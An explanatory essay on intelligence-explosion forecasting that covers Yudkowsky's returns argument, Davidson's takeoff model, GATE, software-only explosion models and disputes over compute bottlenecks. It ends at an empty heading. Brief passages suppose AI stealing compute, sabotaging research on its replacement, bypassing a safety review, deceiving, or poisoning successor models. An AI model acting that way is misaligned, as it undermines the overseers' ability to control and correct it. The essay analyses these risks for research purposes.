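In the "intelligence fizzle", k is less than 1. Most search problems grow exponentially, so an AI that puts work w into improving itself gets back only about log(w). If w is 1,000 units, the first return is 6.908 units (natural logarithm). Reinvesting this raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Engineers might build an artificial John von Neumann in such a world, but millions of copies would accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and employing people would be cheaper.

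In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while clever people reinvested their discoveries, and on this view machines will continue this process faster. No single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this position to Robin Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

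In the "intelligence explosion", k for prompt improvements is far above 1. Yudkowsky argued that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could do all of these, so its growth should be much steeper than ours. He added that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that large gains in ability don't require exponentially more effort. He called this version of the point "incredibly oversimplified".

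The evidence he gathered on returns is mixed, and most of it has nothing to do with machines' goals. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only a linear rise in its rating, but better software had produced large gains. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion, a gain of about 500 points on roughly a fifth of the computing power.

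One of Yudkowsky's calculations works like a small growth model. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then start to run on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes 9 because the researchers now think twice as fast, the third takes 4.5, and the total time converges on 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe the figures, but he thought that anyone who expects no acceleration has to explain why chips would suddenly become much harder to improve just as AI researchers took over. The calculation assumes nothing about the researchers' preferences except that they keep working.

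### Setting preferences aside

Yudkowsky wanted to study returns separately from several other questions, including whether governments could monitor AI well enough to prevent an explosion. He had noticed that people could avoid both subjects by saying that an explosion doesn't matter because monitors will stop it, and that failed monitoring doesn't matter because an explosion is impossible.

He treated preferences in the same way. Most goals give an agent a reason to become smarter, whether it wants to fill space with happy civilizations or with cheesecakes two hundred metres across. He accepted that a sufficiently competent designer could make an AI that preferred to improve slowly, but nobody needs such a design if even the fastest possible improvement is slow. He therefore proposed to ask first how fast "a rational agency" could improve if it tried to improve as fast as possible and faced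 only today's obstacles.

This proposal assumes the strongest possible motive instead of removing the motive. Similarly, a test of a car's top speed assumes a driver who keeps the accelerator fully pressed, but the result is still a fact about the car. The motive also need not belong to an AI. Yudkowsky wrote "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups, and he named the subject after microeconomics, which studies firms as well as individuals. Goals still enter his paper in three places, and removing the AI's own goals from each would show how much the explosion depends on them.

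### The motive to improve

Suppose an AI has no wish to be smarter and designs experiments because a company assigns them. The company wants a better product than its rivals have. Each experiment yields the same return as before, because an algorithm that halves the cost of training does so regardless of who wanted it. But the company may well reinvest less. Yudkowsky's ideal agency puts everything it can into improvement, while a company also uses its chips to serve customers, and its managers may spend weeks testing a model before letting it work on the next one. His maximum rate is then an upper limit on what the company will achieve.

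The people who could stop an explosion are now directors, voters and officials. Chalmers had already included legal, financial and military prevention among his motivational defeaters, though he doubted that it could succeed indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent AI+, they generally agreed that it would not, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. This was one conversation at one academy, but the reasoning is familiar from arms races. It supplies a strong motive for an explosion and requires no assumption about what a machine wants.

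The explosion therefore doesn't require the AI to want to improve, as long as some organization wants it to and the AI does the work well. But a machine like the one in Good's story, which feared for its job, might deliberately do poor research on its replacement. A forecaster who relies on the organization's motive has to assume that the AI has no strong contrary motive, which is a much weaker assumption than that the AI wants to be smarter.

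### Steering around obstacles

Yudkowsky returned to the uranium pile to explain why an AI is different. A rational agency looks for ways around whatever is slowing it down, unless its preferences forbid them. It buys resources where they are cheapest, and it may steal computing power if the owners have protected it badly. If someone inserts a cadmium rod into the pile, the bricks don't push it out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons.

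Whether an explosion needs this ability depends on the obstacle. A shortage of chips, a lack of good data or a training method that has stopped yielding gains also hinders the company, so its engineers and the AI systems they assign to the problem will look for a way around it. Economists routinely assume that when an input becomes scarce, a firm uses less of it and more of something else, and they don't need to assume that the firm's machines have goals. The company has fewer options than a ruthless AI, since it will usually rent computers rather than steal them, so growth may be slower, but there is still a case for rapid growth.

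A spending limit, a safety review or an order to stop is more like Fermi's rod, because people put it there on purpose. If the AI has no goals beyond its assignments, it has no general reason to resist, and the company can slow the process down if it wants to. Yudkowsky's contrast therefore bears much more on whether people could stop an explosion than on whether one could start. But an AI doesn't need lasting goals to cause trouble. Like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, an automated researcher might get around a barrier to complete its task, such as a safety review that is holding up an experiment. Persistently resisting every attempt at control would take something closer to the coherent agent of the older writing.

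### Intelligence as steering

Goals enter the argument a third time through Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, or skill at steering towards outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering. "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from hive-building bees and dam-building beavers, because a human engineer can look at both hives and dams and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes human engineering from natural selection, which also produces remarkable designs but takes far longer.

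This definition assumes less about agents than it appears to. Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimizer because it produces organisms that rank unusually high in fitness. Evolution doesn't prefer anything, so the ordering can evidently be one that an observer uses to measure results. The definition also requires only an ordering, and the example of the walker with the umbrella showed that an ordering of outcomes isn't enough to settle a choice under uncertainty. A system could therefore be highly intelligent by this definition without having the fixed scale of values that an expected-utility maximizer needs. An automated researcher could satisfy the definition with a different ordering for every task.

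Yudkowsky had devised the definition for other work and thought it awkward for studying growth, because nothing in the historical record corresponds well to how narrow a target a mind can hit. He suggested that it may be wiser to study kinds of growth closer to observable quantities, or simply to say that intelligence is the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that can play chess, price bonds and invent guns. Chalmers's ability G is one way to follow this advice, since in his argument programming skill can explode whether or not anyone calls it intelligence.

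The change of definition means the argument needs another step. If intelligence is the power to reach preferred outcomes in many domains, then an intelligence explosion is by definition an explosion in that power. But if only programming ability is defined as exploding, someone still has to show that skill at science, persuasion or strategy will rise with it. Chalmers suspected that enough abilities would rise together to make the explosion interesting, but he regarded the strength of the correlation as an open question.

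## Compute-centric takeoff models: AI as labour that performs tasks

Ten years after Yudkowsky suggested studying more observable kinds of growth, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published a model of takeoff based on research budgets, chips and the tasks people do at work. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) suggested that readers could see the model as Yudkowsky's paper on returns with numerical forecasts added.

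He asked how long it would take to get from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in the brain, so a plumber performs one when choosing how to fix a leak. He weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. AI can automate a task if handing it over would be profitable after at most a year of adapting the workplace, and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. He admits that the 20% starting point is arbitrary, but it is substantial. Workers earn about half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion, so a fifth of their work is worth about $10 trillion a year.

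*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the research institute Epoch AI, introduces a website where readers can run the model, called the Full Takeoff Model, with their own numbers. Epoch AI also wrote the code and ran the simulations for the report.

### From spending to tasks and back

The model assumes that, with enough computing power, people could have used 2020 algorithms to train AI to do every cognitive task. Davidson's central guess is that this would have taken 10³⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), about 300 billion times the largest publicly known training run as of mid-2022. The model measures a training run's effective compute as the number of operations needed to get the same result with 2020 software.

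For AI that can do 20% of tasks, he guessed 10³² FLOP, a ten-thousandth as much. The evidence for this gap is weak. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggested a factor of about 100. He considered anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible.

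Three quantities determine how fast AI crosses the gap:

effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the training run.

People first spend more on chips and research. The money buys larger training runs, and the research improves chips and software, so effective compute rises. Larger runs produce AI that can do more tasks, and the AI then does them in the ordinary economy, hardware research and software research. This gives the economy more to spend and speeds up research, and the model recalculates everything for the next period.

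Better software speeds this up by making the next training run more effective, which increases the number of tasks AI can do, and by letting the same chips run more AI workers on the tasks AI can already do.

Davidson assumes that investors and governments will "wake up" to AI's potential once it can automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, global spending on chips grows at about 22% a year, and human investment in research grows at 17% for hardware and 25% for software. Each doubling of cumulative hardware research brings about 5.2 doublings in computing per dollar. For software, he sets the returns (r) at 1.25.

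The software figure is the less certain of the two. In his full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson starts from an estimate that research effort in computer vision grew by about 20% a year. Over a similar period, the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms grew by about 52% a year, which gives an r of roughly 2.5. He halves this because researchers get quick feedback on an image benchmark and would get much less when working on something nobody has built before. The simulations allow values from 0.8 to 5, a range that extends above and below 1, the threshold that matters for a software intelligence explosion.

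### Why unlimited AI labour has limited effects

A production function is a formula that turns inputs into output. The Full Takeoff Model has three, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each takes capital, human labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general productivity factor. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simplified version for software research:

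I = L^(1−f) × C^f.

Here I is total research input, L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of tasks that AI does. Growth in C adds f times C's growth rate to the growth rate of I. If effective compute grows about 2.7-fold each year (a continuously compounded rate of 100%), AI's contribution matches the 25% growth in human investment once AI does a quarter of the tasks.

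In this version, extra AI labour always increases research input. If AI does half the tasks, each hundredfold rise in C raises research input tenfold. The full model limits these gains more, because extra work on one task is a poor substitute for missing work on another. For example, a law firm gains little from unlimited drafts if its partners must still read every one.

Economists represent this with a function that has constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Leaving capital aside, it looks like this:

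Y = [f × a^ρ + (1 − f) × h^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where Y is output, a is the amount of AI work on each automated task, and h is the amount of human work on each remaining task. The parameter ρ controls substitution. If ρ is 1, work on one task fully replaces work on another. As ρ falls far below zero, the scarcest task alone comes to determine output. Davidson's best guess is −0.5.

Suppose that h starts at 1 and AI then automates half the tasks. The workers move to the other half, so h becomes 2. If AI does as much on each of its tasks as the workers do on each of theirs, output doubles. If AI does ten times as much as that, output reaches about 4.6 times its original level, and if it does a hundred times as much, about 6.6 times. However many AI systems there are, output never exceeds 8 times its original level. For this value of ρ, the limit is 1/(1 − f)³, which is about 2 when AI does 20% of tasks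 and 64 when it does 75%. The limit therefore rises much more when AI automates the last few tasks than when it automates the first few.

Even full automation has a limited effect, because machines and equipment do a fixed share of the work. Davidson estimates, in what he calls a wild guess, that unlimited AI labour with no new equipment would raise world output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the chips used to run experiments take the place of equipment, so the model includes a compute bottleneck.

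### Where the three years come from

The simplest estimate ignores any help from AI. Effective compute must grow by four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), and human investment adds about half an order of magnitude a year, so this takes eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully and adding some bottlenecks raises the estimate to about twelve years. Including the research and other work that AI does lowers it to about five.

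Davidson's headline of three years is rounded from 2.9, the median of 10,000 simulations with varied parameters. A tenth of the simulations that reached full automation by 2100 took less than 0.8 years, and a tenth took more than 12.5. The median is below five years partly because he rejected parameter combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which left a smaller typical gap. The simulations also allow for research being easier to automate than other work. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for the same interval, so the figure is best read as "a few years".

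The median time for AI to go from being able to do 20% of AI research tasks to 100% is 4.3 years. This is longer than the median for the whole economy because AI may already be able to do most research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks elsewhere, so the period starts earlier. Both estimates measure what AI *could* automate, and employers may take much longer to hand the work over. After adjusting for the model's omissions, Davidson kept a median of three years for the whole economy but widened the range, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20. He expected AI far beyond human level to follow in less than another year unless people deliberately slowed down.

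None of this requires a sudden jump in ability. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope can be continuous and still terrifying.

The takeoffs of under a year depend heavily on buying more chips. If the gap is only a factor of 100, one company could cross it by buying most of a large chipmaker's output for a year and making its training run 100 times bigger. This would not require AI to have improved itself at all, although in some of these simulations AI has also automated much of AI research before the measured takeoff begins.

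The result depends most on how much compute full automation requires. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034. Progress since 2023 makes the lower requirement look more plausible than it did then. For a fixed final requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but also makes it end earlier, because the weaker AI arrives sooner and has more time to help.

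### GATE and the choice of how much to invest

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, keeps the chain in which investment increases effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, and automation enlarges the economy, which can then invest more. Investment is endogenous, meaning that the model calculates it. In Davidson's model, spending rises at assumed rates after the wake-up, an approach he calls hacky.

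*GATE* calculates investment using an imaginary social planner, who divides the economy's output among consumption, chips, research and other capital. The planner maximizes a representative household's total consumption, with later consumption discounted. Economists often use such a planner to avoid guessing how the markets for chips and AI will work. This recent growth model therefore does contain a maximizer with a fixed objective, but the maximizer represents human society, and AI is one of the things it buys.

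The planner faces rising costs. A single Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year, or about 10¹⁸ per dollar. Doubling global chip orders would more than double the total cost, because chip factories and their suppliers can't expand smoothly. Hardware and software also approach physical limits, and land or natural resources may hold back growth even after AI does most of the work.

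Software improves according to this equation:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ,

where S is software efficiency, I is the money spent on software research, and θ sets how productive that money is. If φ is positive, improvements get harder to find. With φ equal to 1, for example, software that is twice as good improves half as fast on the same budget. If λ is below 1, doubling the budget less than doubles the pace. An equation of the same form governs hardware, with one practical difference: better software improves every existing chip, but better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips.

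AI accelerates research in *GATE* by making the economy richer, so the planner can spend more on research. In Davidson's model, AI also does the research tasks itself, which gives a more direct route to an intelligence explosion.

In both models, AI can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute at run time. In *GATE*'s example, a system trained with 10³⁰ FLOP and given 100 times the usual run-time compute performs like one trained with 10³¹. This trade-off holds only over a few orders of magnitude. When Davidson added a similar trade-off to his model, his best-guess date for full automation became about five years earlier.

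Davidson gives a probability distribution over the length of takeoff, while *GATE* is mainly a tool for comparing scenarios. Growth can accelerate in *GATE*, but the pace depends on what people find worth paying for. A planner who is unsure what larger training runs will achieve has reason to invest more cautiously than one who knows, and investors who ignore how their research benefits others will spend too little on it.

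### Labour without wants

The main variables of the two models correspond closely.

| Quantity | Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | Workers in the economy and in research | Workers, who move to other tasks or leave the labour force when AI replaces them |
| Capital | Machines and equipment | Equipment other than AI chips, plus an optional fixed resource such as land |
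| Effective compute | The computing that trains AI and runs AI workers, adjusted for software quality | The same, divided between training and running AI |
| Automation | Share of tasks that AI does | Share of tasks that AI does |
| Hardware efficiency | Operations per dollar | Operations per year per dollar |
| Software efficiency | Value of one operation in 2020 operations | Effective operations per actual operation |
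| Research input | Work by people, AI and equipment | Money spent on research |
| Investment | Rises at assumed rates | The planner's choice |
| General productivity | Follows an assumed path | Left out, apart from AI technology |

Both models represent AI by the work it does and the computing needed to do it. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson supposes that by the time AI can do every cognitive task, doubling the quality of software might take about 4 million researcher-years. If training such an AI took 10³² FLOP over four months, a tenth of the same chips could then run the equivalent of 100 million researchers. By simple division, they would double software quality in about two weeks, though Davidson estimates about a month.

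He also guesses that AI researchers will have a further advantage of about 60 times over people, because they can think faster, never sleep, and are better motivated and coordinated. Motivation enters the model only as part of this multiplier on output, so an AI that works hard because it hopes to outlive its makers counts the same as one that works hard because of how they trained it. Whether something that isn't an agent could do work of this quality is a separate question.

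In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson acknowledges that AI may automate cognitive tasks "without being agentic", and that AI which multiplies the world's cognitive output tenfold may be much less risky if it doesn't make plans or understand who holds power. In another footnote, he explains that the framework fits most naturally with many specialised AI services, none as general as a person. He expected a single system that exceeds people at nearly everything to follow very soon after.

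In his summary, Davidson says the model can forecast milestones such as when AI could automate 30% of research. It can't predict when AI will understand its own situation, when it will excel at deception, or when it would kill everyone if it were misaligned (if its goals conflicted with what people want). He thought these milestones were probably correlated with ones the model does forecast. He also believed that, by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently "if it wanted to". The model helps estimate when AI could do this, but doesn't cover whether it would want to. The introduction to *GATE* lists limitations concerning data, tasks and consumer demand, but none concerning AI's goals.

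### Disputes about the task framework

Both models start from a fixed list of tasks. *GATE* lists this as a weakness, since new tasks could appear as AI takes over old ones, and tasks may depend on each other in complicated ways. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson treats new tasks as new applications of old ones and uses the growing importance of unautomated tasks to represent them. This only partly solves the problem, because work that nobody did in 2020 has no weight in his measure, and it is hard to say in advance how much compute AI would need to learn it.

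In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer noted that AI may also do valuable intellectual work that people can't do. Such work could enlarge the economy and speed up research well before AI takes over the last human task.

The reviewer's most serious objection was to the evidence for the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks. Davidson relied partly on how much compute AI needs to go from weak to strong human performance within one domain, such as Go. But AI has passed the best people in some domains before starting to compete in others. The relevant distance is between the easiest paid task and the hardest, so a comparison within one domain can badly understate it. Several of the estimates are also lower limits, which should be combined by relying on the highest, but Davidson roughly averaged them. This objection seems right, and it implies a slower takeoff.

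The same reviewer still thought takeoff might well come sooner and go faster than the model suggests. A new technique can let AI do new kinds of things, as when language models began to reason in steps before answering, and measuring how much compute AI needs to reach an old benchmark score may not capture this. *GATE*'s allowance for longer thinking captures part of it, but the modeller still has to know how much the technique helps.

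Multiplying computing power by a single number for each algorithm's quality may also be too simple, because some algorithms gain a larger advantage as computing power grows. The reviewer compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. On one set of measurements, an LSTM's compute had to grow as the 1.18th power of a transformer's to match its performance. If total compute rises by a factor of 10¹², the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 10^(12 × 0.18), or about 150.

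Finally, the reviewer questioned the absence of delays between inventing an AI system and putting it to work. The simplest equations for an explosion imply that progress approaches infinity at a finite date. With a fixed delay of six months, that couldn't happen, though progress could still be very fast. Davidson accepts that delays would slow the economy's takeoff, but he expects much shorter ones in AI research, where companies face fewer regulations and don't have to persuade wary customers.

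## Software-only models: research that improves the researchers

In Davidson's 2023 model, AI progress speeds up partly because people keep buying more chips. Later papers examine whether better software alone could sustain the acceleration with a fixed stock of chips. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson point out that the answer matters to governments because most proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking chips or setting thresholds in computing power. Those measures would quickly become outdated if the same chips could run far more capable AI a few months later.

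### The condition for an explosion

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how many human-equivalent researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, and let R be the total amount of software research so far. By the definition of r, S doubles r times whenever R doubles:

S = a × R^r,

where a is a constant. Once AI does all the research, the amount of new research each month is proportional to S, so

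dR/dt = c × R^r,

where c is another constant. If r is exactly 1, R grows exponentially. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as R does, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. If r is below 1, R keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate. With r at 0.5, for example, R eventually grows as the square of time, and software improves in a straight line.

Doubling S requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

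Forethought illustrates this with AIs that write papers. At first, the chips can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. But the easiest ideas have been used, and the next doubling takes six papers, which two AIs need three months to write. The one after that takes 18 papers, or 4.5 months' work for four AIs. Each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last and takes 50% longer, so progress slows, and the tenth doubling would come about 19 years after the start.

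Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Ideas still get harder to find, but two AIs can write three papers in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps needing 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. The total stays under 8 months, however many doublings there are. The tenth doubling comes after about seven and a half months, when the chips are running 1,024 AIs. The value of r is about 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.71 in the explosion.

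The AIs in this example need less compute to run over time, but they never get smarter. To include improvements in ability, the paper counts any change as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

A fizzle, in which each doubling takes longer than the last, can still be fast. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which is about a 30-fold improvement in less than a year. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. No real technology can improve infinitely, so r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. According to the paper, there is no good reason to expect those limits to lie only slightly above the level of the first automated researchers.

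The derivation assumes that each doubling of cumulative research yields a constant number of doublings in software. Solar panels and transistors have roughly followed this pattern for decades, with cumulative production in place of research. The evidence for AI research is mostly indirect, and Forethought lists this among the assumptions that could overturn the analysis if they are wrong.

### Estimates of r

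Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate r from periods when people did the work. They compare how fast software improved with how fast the research behind it grew.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports estimates of r for five kinds of software. The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test each proposed change. Epoch measured research by the number of tests, and converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced it. It estimated r at about 0.83, just below the threshold of 1. The standard error is 0.15, so the true value could be above 1.

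For the other four kinds, Epoch had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people who published relevant work. It started with a wide range for r and updated it on this single data point. Forethought lists the central estimates as 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimization. Forethought gives most weight to computer vision, where Epoch's 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

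All four central estimates of r exceed 1, but none by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI concluded that the data are consistent with a software intelligence explosion but are not strong evidence for one. Software does look unusual compared with the American economy as a whole, for which an earlier study put r at about 0.32 and Epoch's replication put it at about 0.25.

The computer vision figure tracks how much computing power it takes to train a system, whereas the loop depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run afterwards. Forethought argues that this difference makes 1.4 too low, because a company can use more efficient training to build a more capable model.

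A more serious problem is that researchers' stock of chips was growing throughout the period. More chips allow more experiments, so some of the progress that these estimates attribute to people may be due to hardware. Forethought's best guess for r is between 1 and 4 with growing hardware and between 0.5 and 2 with fixed hardware. The fixed-hardware range includes both a clear fizzle and a rapid explosion.

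### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned these estimates into a forecast. Their simulation starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labour by 900. They assume that the supply of chips stays constant and that people never pause the work to check its safety or legality.

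Three parameters drive most of the results.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly opinion. In one survey, five AI researchers gave answers that imply a speed-up of about 10 times when asked for a total, and about 28 times when asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple economic formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden settled on 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

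The estimate of r starts from Epoch's 1.4. It doubles to 2.8 because more efficient training also allows more capable models, then rises to 4 to account for techniques that improve a model after its main training. It falls to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing. It falls again to 1.7 because researchers have been able to pick the easiest ideas each time hardware reached a new scale, which they couldn't do with fixed hardware. Finally, it falls to 1.2 because returns usually worsen as a field matures. With this many judgements in a row, the result could easily have been below 1.

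Davidson and Houlden estimate the limits of software by comparing AI with the brain. A person's first 30 years of learning take perhaps 10²⁴ operations, and they suppose that training the first automated researcher takes 10²⁸, so matching the brain would be a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency. The brain itself is probably far from optimal. It has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in those 30 years, much less than engineers would use to train an artificial network of that size. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by a factor of between a million and 10¹⁶ in all. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

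They also allow for the difficulty of dividing research among many workers. In their median case, doubling the research labour raises the pace of progress by only about 23%. Each doubling then takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p is about 0.3. With r at 1.2, this is about 97% as long, compared with 89% under the simpler formula.

The simulations give a 57% chance that software alone compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, and an 18% chance for at least ten years of progress. The chances of the same gains happening within four months are 41% and 12%. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, and the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

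When every parameter in their model is set to its median, the forecast depends more on the arrival of a huge new workforce of AI researchers than on the feedback loop. Software progress jumps to eight times its recent pace as soon as the company deploys them. Feedback then raises the pace by only about another 16% before r falls below 1, after eight doublings, and progress begins to slow. The year produces a little over three years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. A constant eightfold software speed-up would have produced four, since software accounts for half of recent progress in the model. The loop matters much more in the extreme simulations, where r starts well above 1 and the limits are far away.

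One of the adjustments to r can also be challenged even if we accept the rest of the model. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour and computing power contribute equally to software research. If both had grown at the same rate in the past, freezing the supply of chips would halve r, from 4 to 2, and the remaining adjustments would take it below 1. Davidson and Houlden instead lower r only to 3 for the freeze. One of their reasons is that more chips haven't allowed more of the most important experiments, which are almost as large as the biggest training runs and have grown with them.

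### The compute bottleneck

Davidson set out the strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). AI research relies on experiments, and experiments need chips, so even a million brilliant researchers would spend most of their time waiting if they had to share one small computer.

The precise version uses the same kind of production function as Davidson's 2023 model:

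pace = [0.5 × C^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

C is the computing power for experiments and L is research labour, both equal to 1 today, and ρ again controls substitution. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit while C stays at 1, L^ρ approaches zero and the pace can't exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, the maximum is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress less than six times as fast as it is now.

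Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15. The table shows how much the choice of ρ matters, including for the 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden assume.

| ρ | Maximum speed-up | Speed-up from 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 30 |
| −0.15 | 102 | 13 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 |

Davidson and Houlden's model sets ρ to 0, so it has no hard limit of this kind. Eth and Davidson's earlier paper made the same assumption. Soon after that paper came out, Davidson wrote that 0 was probably a little too high and that the true value was most likely between −0.2 and 0.

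He gives several reasons for rejecting the lower estimates. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can grow even when the number of chips doesn't. And AI companies need only one good way to work around the shortage of chips. They might learn more from small experiments, stop unpromising ones early or improve the tools around a model without retraining it.

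Davidson also considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, which would rule out any ρ below about −0.3. This argument is weaker than his others because sceptics dispute what abundant labour could achieve, and his view of that rests on his own reasoning and conversations with researchers. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure directly how well labour can replace computing power, using data on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of computing fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies bought far more computing per employee. From the size of this shift, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Any value above 1 means labour can replace computing power well enough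 to avoid a hard bottleneck, and the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Such experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than computing became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimate the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require new ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible because it would allow even a fixed team of people to start an explosion.

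They don't claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always uses a third as much computing power for research as for training. They warn that this assumption, which holds the number of large experiments constant, could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Whitfill and Wu's results still expose a tension between two arguments for the forecast. Davidson and Houlden keep r high partly by arguing that large experiments matter most and haven't become more common. But if large experiments matter most, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests a severe bottleneck. Davidson replies that large experiments may not be necessary, since the world can now run fewer of them than ten years ago and progress hasn't slowed. If small experiments are enough, though, the growing supply of chips did give researchers more useful experiments in the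 past, and the historical estimates of r may attribute too much of the progress to labour.

Davidson gives a modest probability, 10–40%, that an explosion could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

### Training time and data

Training a leading model can take months, which could slow the loop even if research were instant. Companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their model in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. Their headline probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points.

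Data may be harder to replace. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If larger models follow the same pattern, most of the software progress in historical estimates came from better data.

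Forethought has replied to a similar objection in its newsletter. It argues that software progress means getting the same capability from both less computing power and less data, so the loop doesn't depend on a growing supply of data. This answers the worry that AI companies will run out of text, but only partly answers Patel and Han. The newer datasets in their experiment came both from wider searches of the internet and from better selection and cleaning of the results, and their total doesn't separate the two. An automated researcher could, at least in principle, improve the selection and cleaning indefinitely, but it can't search more of the internet than exists.

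These disputes are about returns, chips and data. Nobody on either side argues that the loop depends on whether AI wants to become smarter. Among its precautions, Forethought's paper recommends safeguards to prevent a misaligned AI from "poisoning" the development of its successors.

### Evidence of acceleration in 2026

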